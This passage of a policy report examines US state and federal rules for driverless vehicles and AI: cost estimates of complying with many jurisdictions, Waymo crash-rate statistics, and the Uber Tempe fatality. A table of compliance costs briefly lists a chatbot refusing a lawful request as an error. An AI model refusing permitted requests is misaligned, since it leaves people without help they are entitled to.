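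California, for example, bans driverless trucks on most slow local roads. To challenge the ban under this provision, federal officials would first need a federal regulation that is less strict. They could then argue that the ban makes long-distance freight too costly, and California would reply that it keeps heavy trucks away from children and cyclists. A truck company could not sue under the provision, so it would have to wait for federal officials to act.

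Federal regulators have rarely overridden state trucking rules. In 2018 they overrode California's rules on meal and rest breaks for truck drivers, and an appeals court upheld the decision by deferring to the regulators' reading of the statute. The Supreme Court has since told judges to interpret such statutes for themselves, so courts might not uphold a similar decision on driverless trucks.

#### Whether the House passed it

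The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, but the full House has not passed it. Headlines such as "House Passes", on the alert by Peters and colleagues, have caused confusion, although the alert's text describes only the committee's vote.

After the November elections, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated or voted on the bill and was unlikely to do so in the few working days left. Congress has instead extended the existing transport law until 11 December 2026, according to *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026). Rick Larsen, the Democrat expected to lead the committee from January, wants to base a new bill on this one, though Davis, who works for a group that campaigns for safer streets and public transport,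 wants Larsen to start again. The truck provisions could therefore return in 2027, but a company planning routes now should base them on state law.

### The September 2026 strategy

The Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026, for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The strategy creates no binding duties and does not change how authority is divided between the federal government and the states. Its four goals are safety, regulatory certainty, American innovation, and highways on which automated vehicles can easily cross state lines.

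The most important plan is for NHTSA to develop minimum standards for the competence of driving software. These would fill a gap in federal rules that states now cover. Because a state's vehicle standard has to match a federal one on the same subject, a binding federal test could also displace parts of California's safety review, even without a new law from Congress. Such a test is some way off, because NHTSA is still preparing the request for comments that comes before a proposed rule.

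Rules for operating automated trucks are also late. Federal officials had scheduled a proposal for August 2026 but had not published it when the Department of Transportation released its automated vehicle strategy, according to *What DOT's Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking* (Lockridge, 2026). The department said it would encourage states to make their road rules more consistent but would not preempt them.

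Federal researchers are working on a smaller project that may help engineers sooner. They are putting traffic rules into machine-readable form so that driving systems can comply in different jurisdictions. If states kept these files up to date, each company would no longer have to convert every traffic code into its own rule records. States could keep different rules, and companies would find them much easier to follow.

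### What each side wants

Truck companies' main complaint about state rules is that they change at the border. A driverless truck that may legally leave Phoenix for Los Angeles needs a human driver at the California line unless its developer has a California permit for driverless testing or deployment. Jenkins reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) that the industry says driverless trucks will save lives and ease a driver shortage.

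That is a good argument for a national standard but a weaker one for removing state permits before the standard exists. Until then, somebody has to judge whether the software can drive, and only the states do this in advance. Some companies accept the states' role. A vice president of Kodiak, a truck developer that had waited for access to California, praised the new regulations for "ensuring strong state oversight" (Transport Topics).

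San Francisco complains that it bears the disruption but does not issue the permits. During a power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars there stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the Assembly paper. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the streets. In 2023 the county's transportation authority had unsuccessfully asked the utilities commission to refuse Waymo's request to expand.

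Companies can reply that a taxi in the Bay Area may cross several city boundaries in one trip, and that requiring a permit from each city would make such trips impractical. The new state rules on emergency calls and geofencing also answer part of the complaint. San Francisco's leaders have not insisted on local control, and in July 2026 they backed a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards for keeping driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). A city most needs a duty that somebody will enforce quickly, and any level of government could impose it.

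Unions object to driverless trucks over both safety and jobs. In August 2026 the truck drivers' union in California sued to overturn the state's heavy-vehicle rules. Teamsters (2026) argue that the DMV avoided a full economic study by using a procedure for changes worth less than $50 million in their first year, and that it wrongly predicted no job losses. The union suggests in its complaint that the rules could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 employee driving jobs, according to Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, promised to reverse the rules if elected.

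The DMV's prediction of no job losses is hard to believe for a technology whose purpose is to drive without drivers. Its defenders could point out that the estimate had to cover the first year, when companies would still be working through their test miles, whereas the union's figure has no date attached. The union could win on procedure without proving that the trucks are dangerous, but the state might then carry out the missing study and adopt the same rules again. Requiring a human in every truck would protect jobs more directly, but it would remove most of the reason to automate.

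Safety groups generally support driverless vehicles in principle but want more testing and stricter evaluation before companies deploy them, according to the Congressional Research Service. One such group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, found in a 2026 poll that 85% of Americans were concerned about driverless trucks and 81% about driverless cars, and that 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll measures public trust and cannot show how dangerous the vehicles are.

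Supporters of faster deployment reply that human drivers are involved in crashes that kill around 40,000 Americans a year, so delaying a safer driver would lead to more deaths. This argument depends on the driverless vehicle being safer in the places and conditions where it will operate. A permit system in which officials ask for evidence of this before deployment is compatible with both positions, provided they decide promptly and say what would satisfy them. California now asks for this evidence but has not yet said how much is enough.

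## Counting the cost of complying in many places

A company that complies with many sets of rules pays for more than lawyers and permits. Its costs fall into five groups, and most published estimates mainly cover the first two.

| Cost | Example | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | A lawyer decides whether Illinois's therapy ban covers a self-care chatbot | The number of laws and how often they change |
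| Building | An engineer blocks job rejections until an applicant has received a notice | The number of different behaviours |
| Testing | A team rechecks every local version after a model update | Versions multiplied by releases |
| Errors | People in Indiana get the Illinois version, or a chatbot refuses a lawful request | The number of users and the quality of the location check |
| Features never launched | People in Illinois cannot use an app that its maker withdrew | Strict or unclear rules and high penalties |

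Some of this spending is wasted. Companies that prepared for Colorado's 2024 AI act paid for advice on a law that never took effect. The loss from features that never launched is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows how many people would have used them.

### How versions and tests multiply

Fifty states can produce at most 50 of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations of ten yes-or-no rules, because each state has only one combination at a time. States with the same rules can share a version of the AI system. City rules could add a few more combinations.

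Testing grows faster than one would expect from the number of laws. Running 200 tests on each of 50 versions for 12 releases a year takes 120,000 runs, compared with 2,400 for one version. If 1% of runs give unclear results and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each of them, the review takes 200 hours a year for 50 versions and four hours for one.

The team can save time by testing only six versions, which are enough to cover every pair of settings among ten yes-or-no rules. One way is to switch all the rules off in the first version, then switch each rule on in a different set of three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three from five, so every rule gets its own pattern. This reduces the yearly total to 14,400 runs. The method finds faults caused by one rule or by two rules interacting, but it can miss a fault that occurs only when three interact.

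### When a local version pays

A local version of an AI system is worth making when the expense of building and maintaining it, plus the losses from its errors, is less than the value lost by applying one place's strict rule to everyone else.

Take the chatbot with one million users, 4% of them in a state that bans one of its features. Its location check misses 2,000 people in the state and wrongly places 19,200 outsiders there. Each user values the feature at *v* dollars a year. All the numbers in this example are invented:

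- Building the local version costs $60,000, or $20,000 a year over three years.
- Upkeep and testing cost $40,000 a year.
- Each missed resident brings a 0.1% chance of a $10,000 fine, or $10 on average, which comes to $20,000 a year.
- The misplaced outsiders lose the feature, which costs 19,200*v*.

Applying the ban everywhere would take the feature from all 960,000 outsiders, a loss of 960,000*v*. The local version therefore pays if:

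80,000 + 19,200*v* < 960,000*v*

The local version breaks even if users value the feature at about 8.5 cents each. If they value it at 50 cents, the local version costs $89,600 a year and prevents a loss of $480,000. If the rule only requires a notice that each user would pay one cent to avoid, the company should show the notice to everyone.

The break-even value depends on the size of the state and, much more, on the size of the company:

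| Users | Share in the state | Break-even value per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4% | $0.085 |
| 1 million | 12% | $0.14 |
| 10,000 | 4% | $6.40 |

The small company needs a feature that is worth about 75 times as much to each user, because it spreads the same engineering cost over fewer users. So it will more often apply the strict rule everywhere. It may withdraw from the state if both other options cost more than the state's customers bring in.

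The value lost includes what users lose as well as the company's lost revenue. A company that counts only its revenue will choose the strict rule too often. But if the rule would also protect people in other states, that benefit reduces the loss.

### California's official estimate

In 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency completed a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire. State law requires an economic assessment of major regulations, so this package has some of the most detailed official figures on what AI rules cost. The agency's final statement of reasons gives these ten-year costs to business:

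| Part of the package | Cost over ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $3.44 billion | 71% |
| Risk assessments | $621 million | 13% |
| Automated decisions | $448 million | 9% |
| Other updates | $328 million | 7% |

The agency expects the rules on automated decisions to apply to 5,233 firms. The cost works out to about $86,000 per firm over ten years, or $8,600 a year.

The agency's revisions lowered the estimated cost of the whole package from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Some of this reduction is a real saving. For example, the automated-decision rules now cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. But the agency also lowered the estimate without reducing anybody's work, by no longer counting some of the audit hours as a cost of the new rules. It had decided that existing law already required every business to have a security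 framework.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the benefits at $282 billion over ten years, all from avoided cybercrime, which the agency credits to the audits and risk assessments. The agency put no dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules, such as a rejected applicant's chance to have a person correct a mistake. The $282 billion therefore can't be used to judge those rules, which are the part of the package that deals most directly with AI.

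There are also reasons to doubt the benefit figure. It rose from $186 billion after the agency shortened and delayed the audits. The same form lists a less strict alternative as costing $7.8 billion, more than the final rules would cost, which suggests that the agency did not update the comparison.

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) published a report by Capitol Matrix Consulting on the draft rules, and CalChamber (2025) used it to argue that the agency had drastically underestimated the cost. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) lists what the estimate left out, including the true pay of outside auditors and the costs of out-of-state firms that sell to Californians. The second omission matters most here because those firms have to comply in more than one place.

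Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warn that small businesses in California face nearly $16,000 in yearly compliance costs, and that a coffee-shop owner elsewhere will hesitate to use AI. The agency's figure is $15,831, but it covers the whole package, most of which is cybersecurity audits. The law also has revenue and data-use thresholds that few coffee shops would meet. The agency counted at most 27,659 small businesses in the state that the law covers.

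### Hours estimated by language models

For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours a company would need to comply. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The table compares the chatbots' answers with the official estimates for California's draft rules and for a proposed federal rule on reporting advanced AI models.

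| Rule | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | 380–1,140 |

Rinehart concludes that officials systematically underestimate the work of complying. The evidence is stronger for later years, when all three chatbots' estimates for California's rules were above the official figures, than for the first year, when ChatGPT's were sometimes below. None of the models had access to a company's time sheets. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three companies would be, because they were trained on much of the same text. The method measures only costs, not benefits.

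Official estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. The review found one federal paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

The article's ten-year dollar totals appear to be about ten times too large. It puts the official cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. But the yearly figures it quotes are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. Over ten years, at the article's 2% discount rate, these figures add up to roughly $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion. The estimates in hours do not have this problem.

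In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used the same method on New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. The models estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 each year after. Claude's answer, posted as *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, included 400 to 600 hours in the first year for writing safety protocols.

These hours would be a small expense for the developers that have to work them. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists used for lawyers, 2,810 hours cost about $283,000. The heaviest duties now fall on developers above the $500 million revenue threshold, which New York copied from California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The paperwork would take less than 0.06% of such a developer's revenue. A delayed release could cost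 far more, but the models' estimates don't cover delays.

### Estimates from industry groups

The largest estimates come from groups that want fewer state rules. Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise think tank, estimated that Colorado's 2024 act would lead to about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030. It used an economic model and assumed, without measuring it, that the act would raise production costs by 1% in six industries. Its estimates for AI developers and the wider technology sector range from 328 to 30,359 lost jobs, depending on whether the law slows only venture capital or the whole sector. The study mostly leaves out effects on consumers, including any benefit from less discrimination.

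Crenshaw and Richards then applied the result to the whole country and estimated that up to 713,000 jobs would be lost. They wrote that the institute "projects a 1% decline in productivity", although the 1% was an assumption about production costs. Colorado has since replaced the act, so both numbers are about a law that companies don't have to follow.

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Its calculation has two parts:

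1. A forecast from Penn Wharton, a university budget-research group, has AI adding 1.5% to the economy by 2035. CCIA takes the federal government's usual 17.3% share of the extra output, which comes to $561 billion over the decade.
2. CCIA assumes that uniform rules would increase AI use among federal contractors by 20%. With a 15% productivity gain from AI, costs would fall by 3%, saving $39 billion.

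The first part counts everything AI is expected to add to the economy as a gain from preemption, which assumes AI would add nothing while state laws remained. If state laws held back a tenth of the gain, the figure would be $56 billion. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) had put the total at up to $269 billion, using different growth forecasts. Neither version subtracts the value of anything the state laws protect.

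In a U.S. Chamber of Commerce poll reported by CIO Dive, 65% of small businesses were worried about legal and compliance costs from differing state laws, up 14 percentage points from 2024. A third said they would use AI less if they had to comply with rules like Colorado's and California's. These answers may predict what business owners will do, but the owners were not asked what they had spent.

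### Older figures from Europe

Some numbers in the American debate are older figures from Europe. The best known, that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system, comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* attributes the study to the research centre CEPS and two consultancies. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group, used the figure to argue against US state laws. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites it as an "industry estimate" of about 17% for AI systems generally.

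The study was about an early draft of the EU's AI Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used it to warn that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS (2021) soon objected to this use of the study, replying that setting up a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, but only for a firm that didn't already have one. Commission staff had left this cost out because they believed most AI companies had such systems, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). As in California, much of the disagreement was about what companies would do without the law.

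The choice of method can matter even more. A paper summarised by the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform estimated a small firm's costs under the AI Act at about €4 million when it used a share of the AI market's value, and at €301,200 when it used another method.

Common Sense Institute based part of its Colorado forecast on a 2018 study of EU privacy law by Jia, Jin and Wagman, which found that the average venture deal in the EU raised 39.6% less after the General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation set common rules for the whole EU, so any drop in investment it caused would be a cost of strict rules, and a single national law that was equally strict could have the same effect.

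The other estimates have this problem too. To measure the compliance cost of a patchwork, somebody would have to compare many different state laws with one national law that protects people equally well. The California, Colorado and EU figures each cover the cost of a single set of rules, and CCIA assumes how much uniform rules would help.

### Whether it is cheaper to meet every rule

Etemad argues that a company should meet every rule that might apply, because this costs less than paying lawyers to find the legal minimum. If most rules only add requirements, the company can adopt one set of controls and reuse its documents. Etemad reports that separate assessments for each Canadian jurisdiction take 12 to 16 weeks per system, compared with six to eight weeks for a unified assessment, and that 60–70% of the content in the separate documents overlaps.

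The evidence that Etemad's framework saves time is weak. Etemad attributes the figures for separate assessments to data from 15 organisations, but the paper's account of its methods does not mention them. The shorter time comes from hypothetical scenarios, and Etemad acknowledges that no real deployment has validated the framework.

The argument is still right for some rules. Suppose legal advice on whether a rule applies costs *A*, complying costs *C*, and the chance that the rule applies is *p*. A company that asks first pays *A* and then, with probability *p*, also pays *C*. It should comply without asking if:

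*C* < *A* / (1 − *p*)

If legal advice costs $10,000 and the rule has a 50% chance of applying, the company should comply without seeking advice when compliance costs less than $20,000. It should add a $2,000 notice right away but consult a lawyer before buying a $100,000 audit. Etemad's price range for an independent audit is $25,000 to $100,000. The threshold would be higher if the lawyer were unsure or the penalty were large, because advice can be wrong.

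A company that meets the strictest rules everywhere still has to read all the laws to know what those rules require, and read them again when they change. The only legal work it saves is deciding which laws apply. Some users also lose features that are lawful where they live, and the approach fails where obeying one law means breaking another.

### Large developers and small deployers

Frontier-model laws put most of their costs on companies that can easily pay them. Rules on hiring, lending and similar decisions affect much smaller firms, because the employer or lender has to give notices and arrange human review.

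California expects a small business to spend $15,831 a year complying with its package of rules and a typical business to spend $19,750. The small business pays about 80% as much, probably from a much smaller income. Legislators can reduce this burden with exemptions. Colorado's 2024 act excused firms with fewer than 50 employees from risk assessments, as S&P Global reported. But an exemption also takes protection away from people who apply for jobs at small firms.

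Suppliers can spread some of the cost across their customers. A company that sells hiring software can build Colorado's notice once and charge thousands of employers slightly more for their subscriptions, though each employer still has to provide a person who can review a rejection. A firm that builds its own tool can't share the cost this way. Etemad estimates that even an organisation with one to five AI systems would need two or three full-time staff in the first year to adopt the whole Canadian framework.

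### What AI agents change

Most published estimates price compliance work at human wages. California's economists assumed that complying with the automated-decision rules would take 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, at $91.14 an hour. AI agents can now do much of this work, such as adding a notice, writing tests and running them on every version. The estimates for building and testing are therefore probably too high for a company that uses agents well.

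If agents cut building and upkeep costs by 80% in the invented example above, the break-even value would fall from 8.5 to 3.4 cents for the large company and from $6.40 to $1.30 for the small one. Local versions would become practical for many more features, and small companies would save the most per user. Expected fines would not change, so their share of the large company's fixed and penalty costs would rise from a quarter to nearly two-thirds. A better location check would then be more valuable to the large company than cheaper code.

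Legal work is harder to hand over to AI. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act, describes growing interest in using them for this. A model can compare a new statute with a company's rule records and draft the changes in minutes. Somebody still has to check the drafts and their citations, because the company pays the fine if they are wrong. AI saves the most on routine reading and the least on unclear phrases such as "would amount to therapy", where a lawyer has to predict what a regulator or court will decide.

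## Whether local rollouts of driverless vehicles produce safety evidence

Defenders of differing state rules often argue that the differences help the country learn. Justice Louis Brandeis made the best-known version of this argument in 1932, in his dissent when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that limited who could make and sell ice. He wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Driverless taxis could be a good test of this argument because the same cars have operated under several states' rules. So far they have produced strong evidence about how often Waymo's cars crash, but almost none about which state's rules make them safer.

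### Why states may experiment too little

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that politicians have weak reasons to be the first to try a policy. They can lose votes if it fails, and if another state's policy succeeds, they can easily copy it.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2015) models this problem mathematically. Suppose a new rule has a 50% chance of working, a rule that works is worth $10 million to any state that adopts it, and each trial costs $4 million. A state on its own would run the trial, because the expected benefit is $5 million. But if a similar neighbour is already running one, a second trial helps the state only if the neighbour's fails and its own succeeds. The chance of that is 25%, so the expected benefit is $2.5 million, and the state does better to wait. Yet the second trial would be worth $5 million to the two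 states together, more than it costs.

Let *p* be the chance of success and *k* the cost as a share of the benefit. The second trial is worth running for the two states together when 2*p*(1 − *p*) > *k*, but the state that pays for it gains only when *p*(1 − *p*) > *k*.

States may also test the wrong rules. In the model, a state that expects its neighbour to copy it picks a rule that suits the neighbour badly, even if that rule suits the state itself a little less well. The neighbour then has to run its own trial, and neither learns much of use from the other. Callander and Harstad propose a central government that later imposes one policy on all of them. States would then compete to have their own rule chosen, which can give them a reason to run more trials and to test rules that others could accept. But some states would end up with a rule they like less.

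Strumpf, in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that central control produces more innovation when local governments are numerous or fairly alike. It may not when they differ a lot, because each then has less to gain from copying the others and more reason to run its own trial.

The theory only partly fits driverless taxis. Companies pay for most of the testing, and a state that lets them in gets the taxis as well as the information. But other states can still easily wait for the results. Virginia's lawmakers, for example, can read Phoenix's crash figures before they decide whether to allow self-driving cars.

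### What makes a difference between states informative

Wiseman and Owen (2018) say in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* that a policy experiment needs more than a difference in policy. It also needs a hypothesis, some control of other influences, data, a written account of the results, and repetition. They accept that real policies seldom meet all of these requirements fully, and they count messier "tin-standard" efforts as experiments too. But they argue that state policies often fall short of even that standard. States may differ in four or five ways at once, or one may adopt its policy in a boom and the other in a recession.

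For driverless vehicles, five conditions matter most:

| Condition | Why it matters | What US rollouts offer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear difference in rules | Otherwise nobody can tell which rule had the effect | California and Arizona differ in permits, reporting and enforcement all at once |
| A common outcome measure | States have to count the same events | Federal crash reports cover every state, but reports of stuck cars do not |
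| Miles driven | A larger fleet has more crashes even if its cars are safer | Waymo publishes its driverless miles; no national rule requires companies to |
| A comparison group | Streets, weather and other drivers differ | Police data on human drivers exist, but need a lot of adjustment |
| Little spillover | A rule that changes cars everywhere leaves nothing to compare | One company usually runs similar software in every city |

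### How many miles it takes

Deaths are the outcome people care about most, but they are so rare that even a dangerous fleet could go a long time without one. If a fleet has a true rate of *r* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/*n*.

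In 2023 the US traffic death rate was about 1.26 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. With one death it would need about 380 million miles, and with two about 500 million.

The benchmark makes a large difference. The national rate covers rural highways, where no robotaxi company has much experience. It also counts deaths, whereas a fleet's record usually counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and one crash can involve several vehicles. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary city roads. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. The study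 also found that Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes in about 50 million miles through 2024. This is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet with the human rate would have a one-in-three chance of the same result.

Waymo has driven much further since then, reaching 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance, so one or none would be good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It includes deaths in a category for crashes that cause serious injuries or worse. Its cars had about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark rate.

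Comparing two sets of rules takes more data than comparing cars with people, because the effect is likely to be smaller. Suppose two states' fleets drive the same distance, and one state's rules reduce crashes by 20%. A study with an 80% chance of detecting this needs about 350 crashes in one state and 280 in the other. The formula for the larger number is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/0.8) / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 354

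The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The table shows how far each fleet would have to drive:

| Outcome | Rate per million miles | Miles needed in each state |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes serious enough to report to police | 1.28 (Waymo, to 2024) | 280 million |
| Crashes with any injury | 0.67 (Waymo, to June 2026) | 530 million |
| Deaths | 0.0126 (US drivers, 2023) | 28 billion |

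Waymo had driven 92 million miles in Phoenix, its largest market, by June 2026. A rule that halved crashes would be far easier to detect, since 49 crashes in one state and 25 in the other would be enough.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best independent study is by Teoh and colleagues. They read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's crash rate with the rate for human drivers in police records from the same urban areas, leaving out freeways. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

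| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% (−84 to −66) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% (−58 to −4) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% (−89 to −37) |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% (−87 to +270) |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% (−75 to −60) |

The city intervals are calculated from the crash counts, with the human rates treated as exact. Austin's result is based on two crashes in about 555,000 miles, a distance reported by Collision Repair Mag. With so few crashes, the cars could be far safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous, so the result was too uncertain to judge Texas's rules by.

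Waymo's own figures run to June 2026 and include Atlanta. They count crashes in which anybody was hurt, again per million miles and without freeways:

| City | Million miles | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% (−78 to −62) |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% (−93 to −87) |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% (−74 to −55) |
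| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% (−92 to −71) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% (−95 to −74) |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% (−85 to −79) |

More driving has settled the question left open in Austin in 2024 and made the rates of some types of crash clearer. Through 2024, Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists. That rate was 19% above the human rate, with an uncertainty interval from 62% below to 269% above. By June 2026, the cars had been in nine cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with 65 predicted from human driving.

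An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles than human drivers did, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

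Insurance claims, which do not depend on the federal crash reports, also suggest that Waymo's vehicles are safer than human drivers. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. The reductions were almost as large compared with people driving recent models alone, which have better safety equipment.

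#### What could be wrong with the comparison

The human benchmark is the weakest part of the evidence. Waymo puts the injury-crash rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, but in the IIHS study it is 1.27. Part of the gap arises because Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the police figure by about 1.5. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, while the IIHS study uses an average for the whole urban area. Both approaches are defensible, but the IIHS average probably understates how difficult Waymo's routes are.

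Injury figures also look better because many driverless cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's reportable driverless crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that somebody was injured in 28% of severe driverless crashes from several companies, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, have also fallen by 82%. This is good evidence against the claim that empty cars explain the whole result.

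Neither objection is large enough to reverse the finding. Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver on the city streets where the cars have operated. This doesn't show that they are safe on freeways or in snow, or that another company's cars are as good. That average is also a modest standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers.

### Problems with the reports

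Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which the driving software was on within 30 seconds of the impact. It designed the reports to find defects, and they are awkward for measuring crash rates. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records and found only 977 separate incidents, because two companies often reported the same one. About a quarter of the incidents were not crashes, did not happen on public roads, or happened while a person was driving. Of the 736 that remained, only 22% seemed serious enough to involve the police.

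Companies filed many of the minor reports because they had to report any physical contact. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. The new reports should be easier to compare with police records, but a drop in reports after that date does not show that the cars improved. The amendment also removed the crash's ZIP code from the form, and NHTSA restored it in September 2025. Researchers need the ZIP code to match crashes to local traffic.

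Jang found other traps in the data:

- Waymo records the operator of a driverless car as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator. A researcher who selects only "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's.
- In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. Fleets tow cars that cannot restart their software, so towing is a poor measure of damage.
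- Companies write the descriptions of their own crashes. In 26 crashes the damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but a language model that read the descriptions agreed in only seven.

The biggest gap in the data is mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Jang worked around this by comparing types of crash. In severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Across all human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit. This method works for every company, but it cannot show whether a company's cars crash more often than people do.

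#### Why disengagements were a poor measure

For years, journalists and investors ranked companies by California's disengagement reports. The reports included miles driven, but the number of disengagements depended too much on the driver and the route for a fair comparison. Suppose one company's drivers take over ten times in 10,000 miles of downtown traffic, and another's take over once in 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads. The second company looks ten times better, although its software might do worse than the first company's downtown.

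The measure also rewarded the wrong behaviour. An attentive test driver takes over whenever the car hesitates, but a driver looking at a phone does not. A company could therefore improve its score by telling drivers to wait longer. The counts ended once cars had no driver to take over, which was when the public most needed information. The replacement measures, such as how often a car gets stuck in traffic, at least cover events that affect other road users.

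### Three failures and what people learned from them

#### Uber in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with a safety driver in each car but without the testing permit California required. Uber argued that it did not need one because a person was always supervising the car. A week later, California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars. Uber then trucked its cars to Arizona, which required no such permit and where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

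On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data and found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path afresh. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

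One death is very little evidence about a fatality rate. If Uber's cars had driven three million miles before the fatal crash, the 95% interval would run from 0.8 to 186 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate. Investigators learned far more from the car's recordings of that one crash, which revealed specific faults that other companies could look for in their own software.

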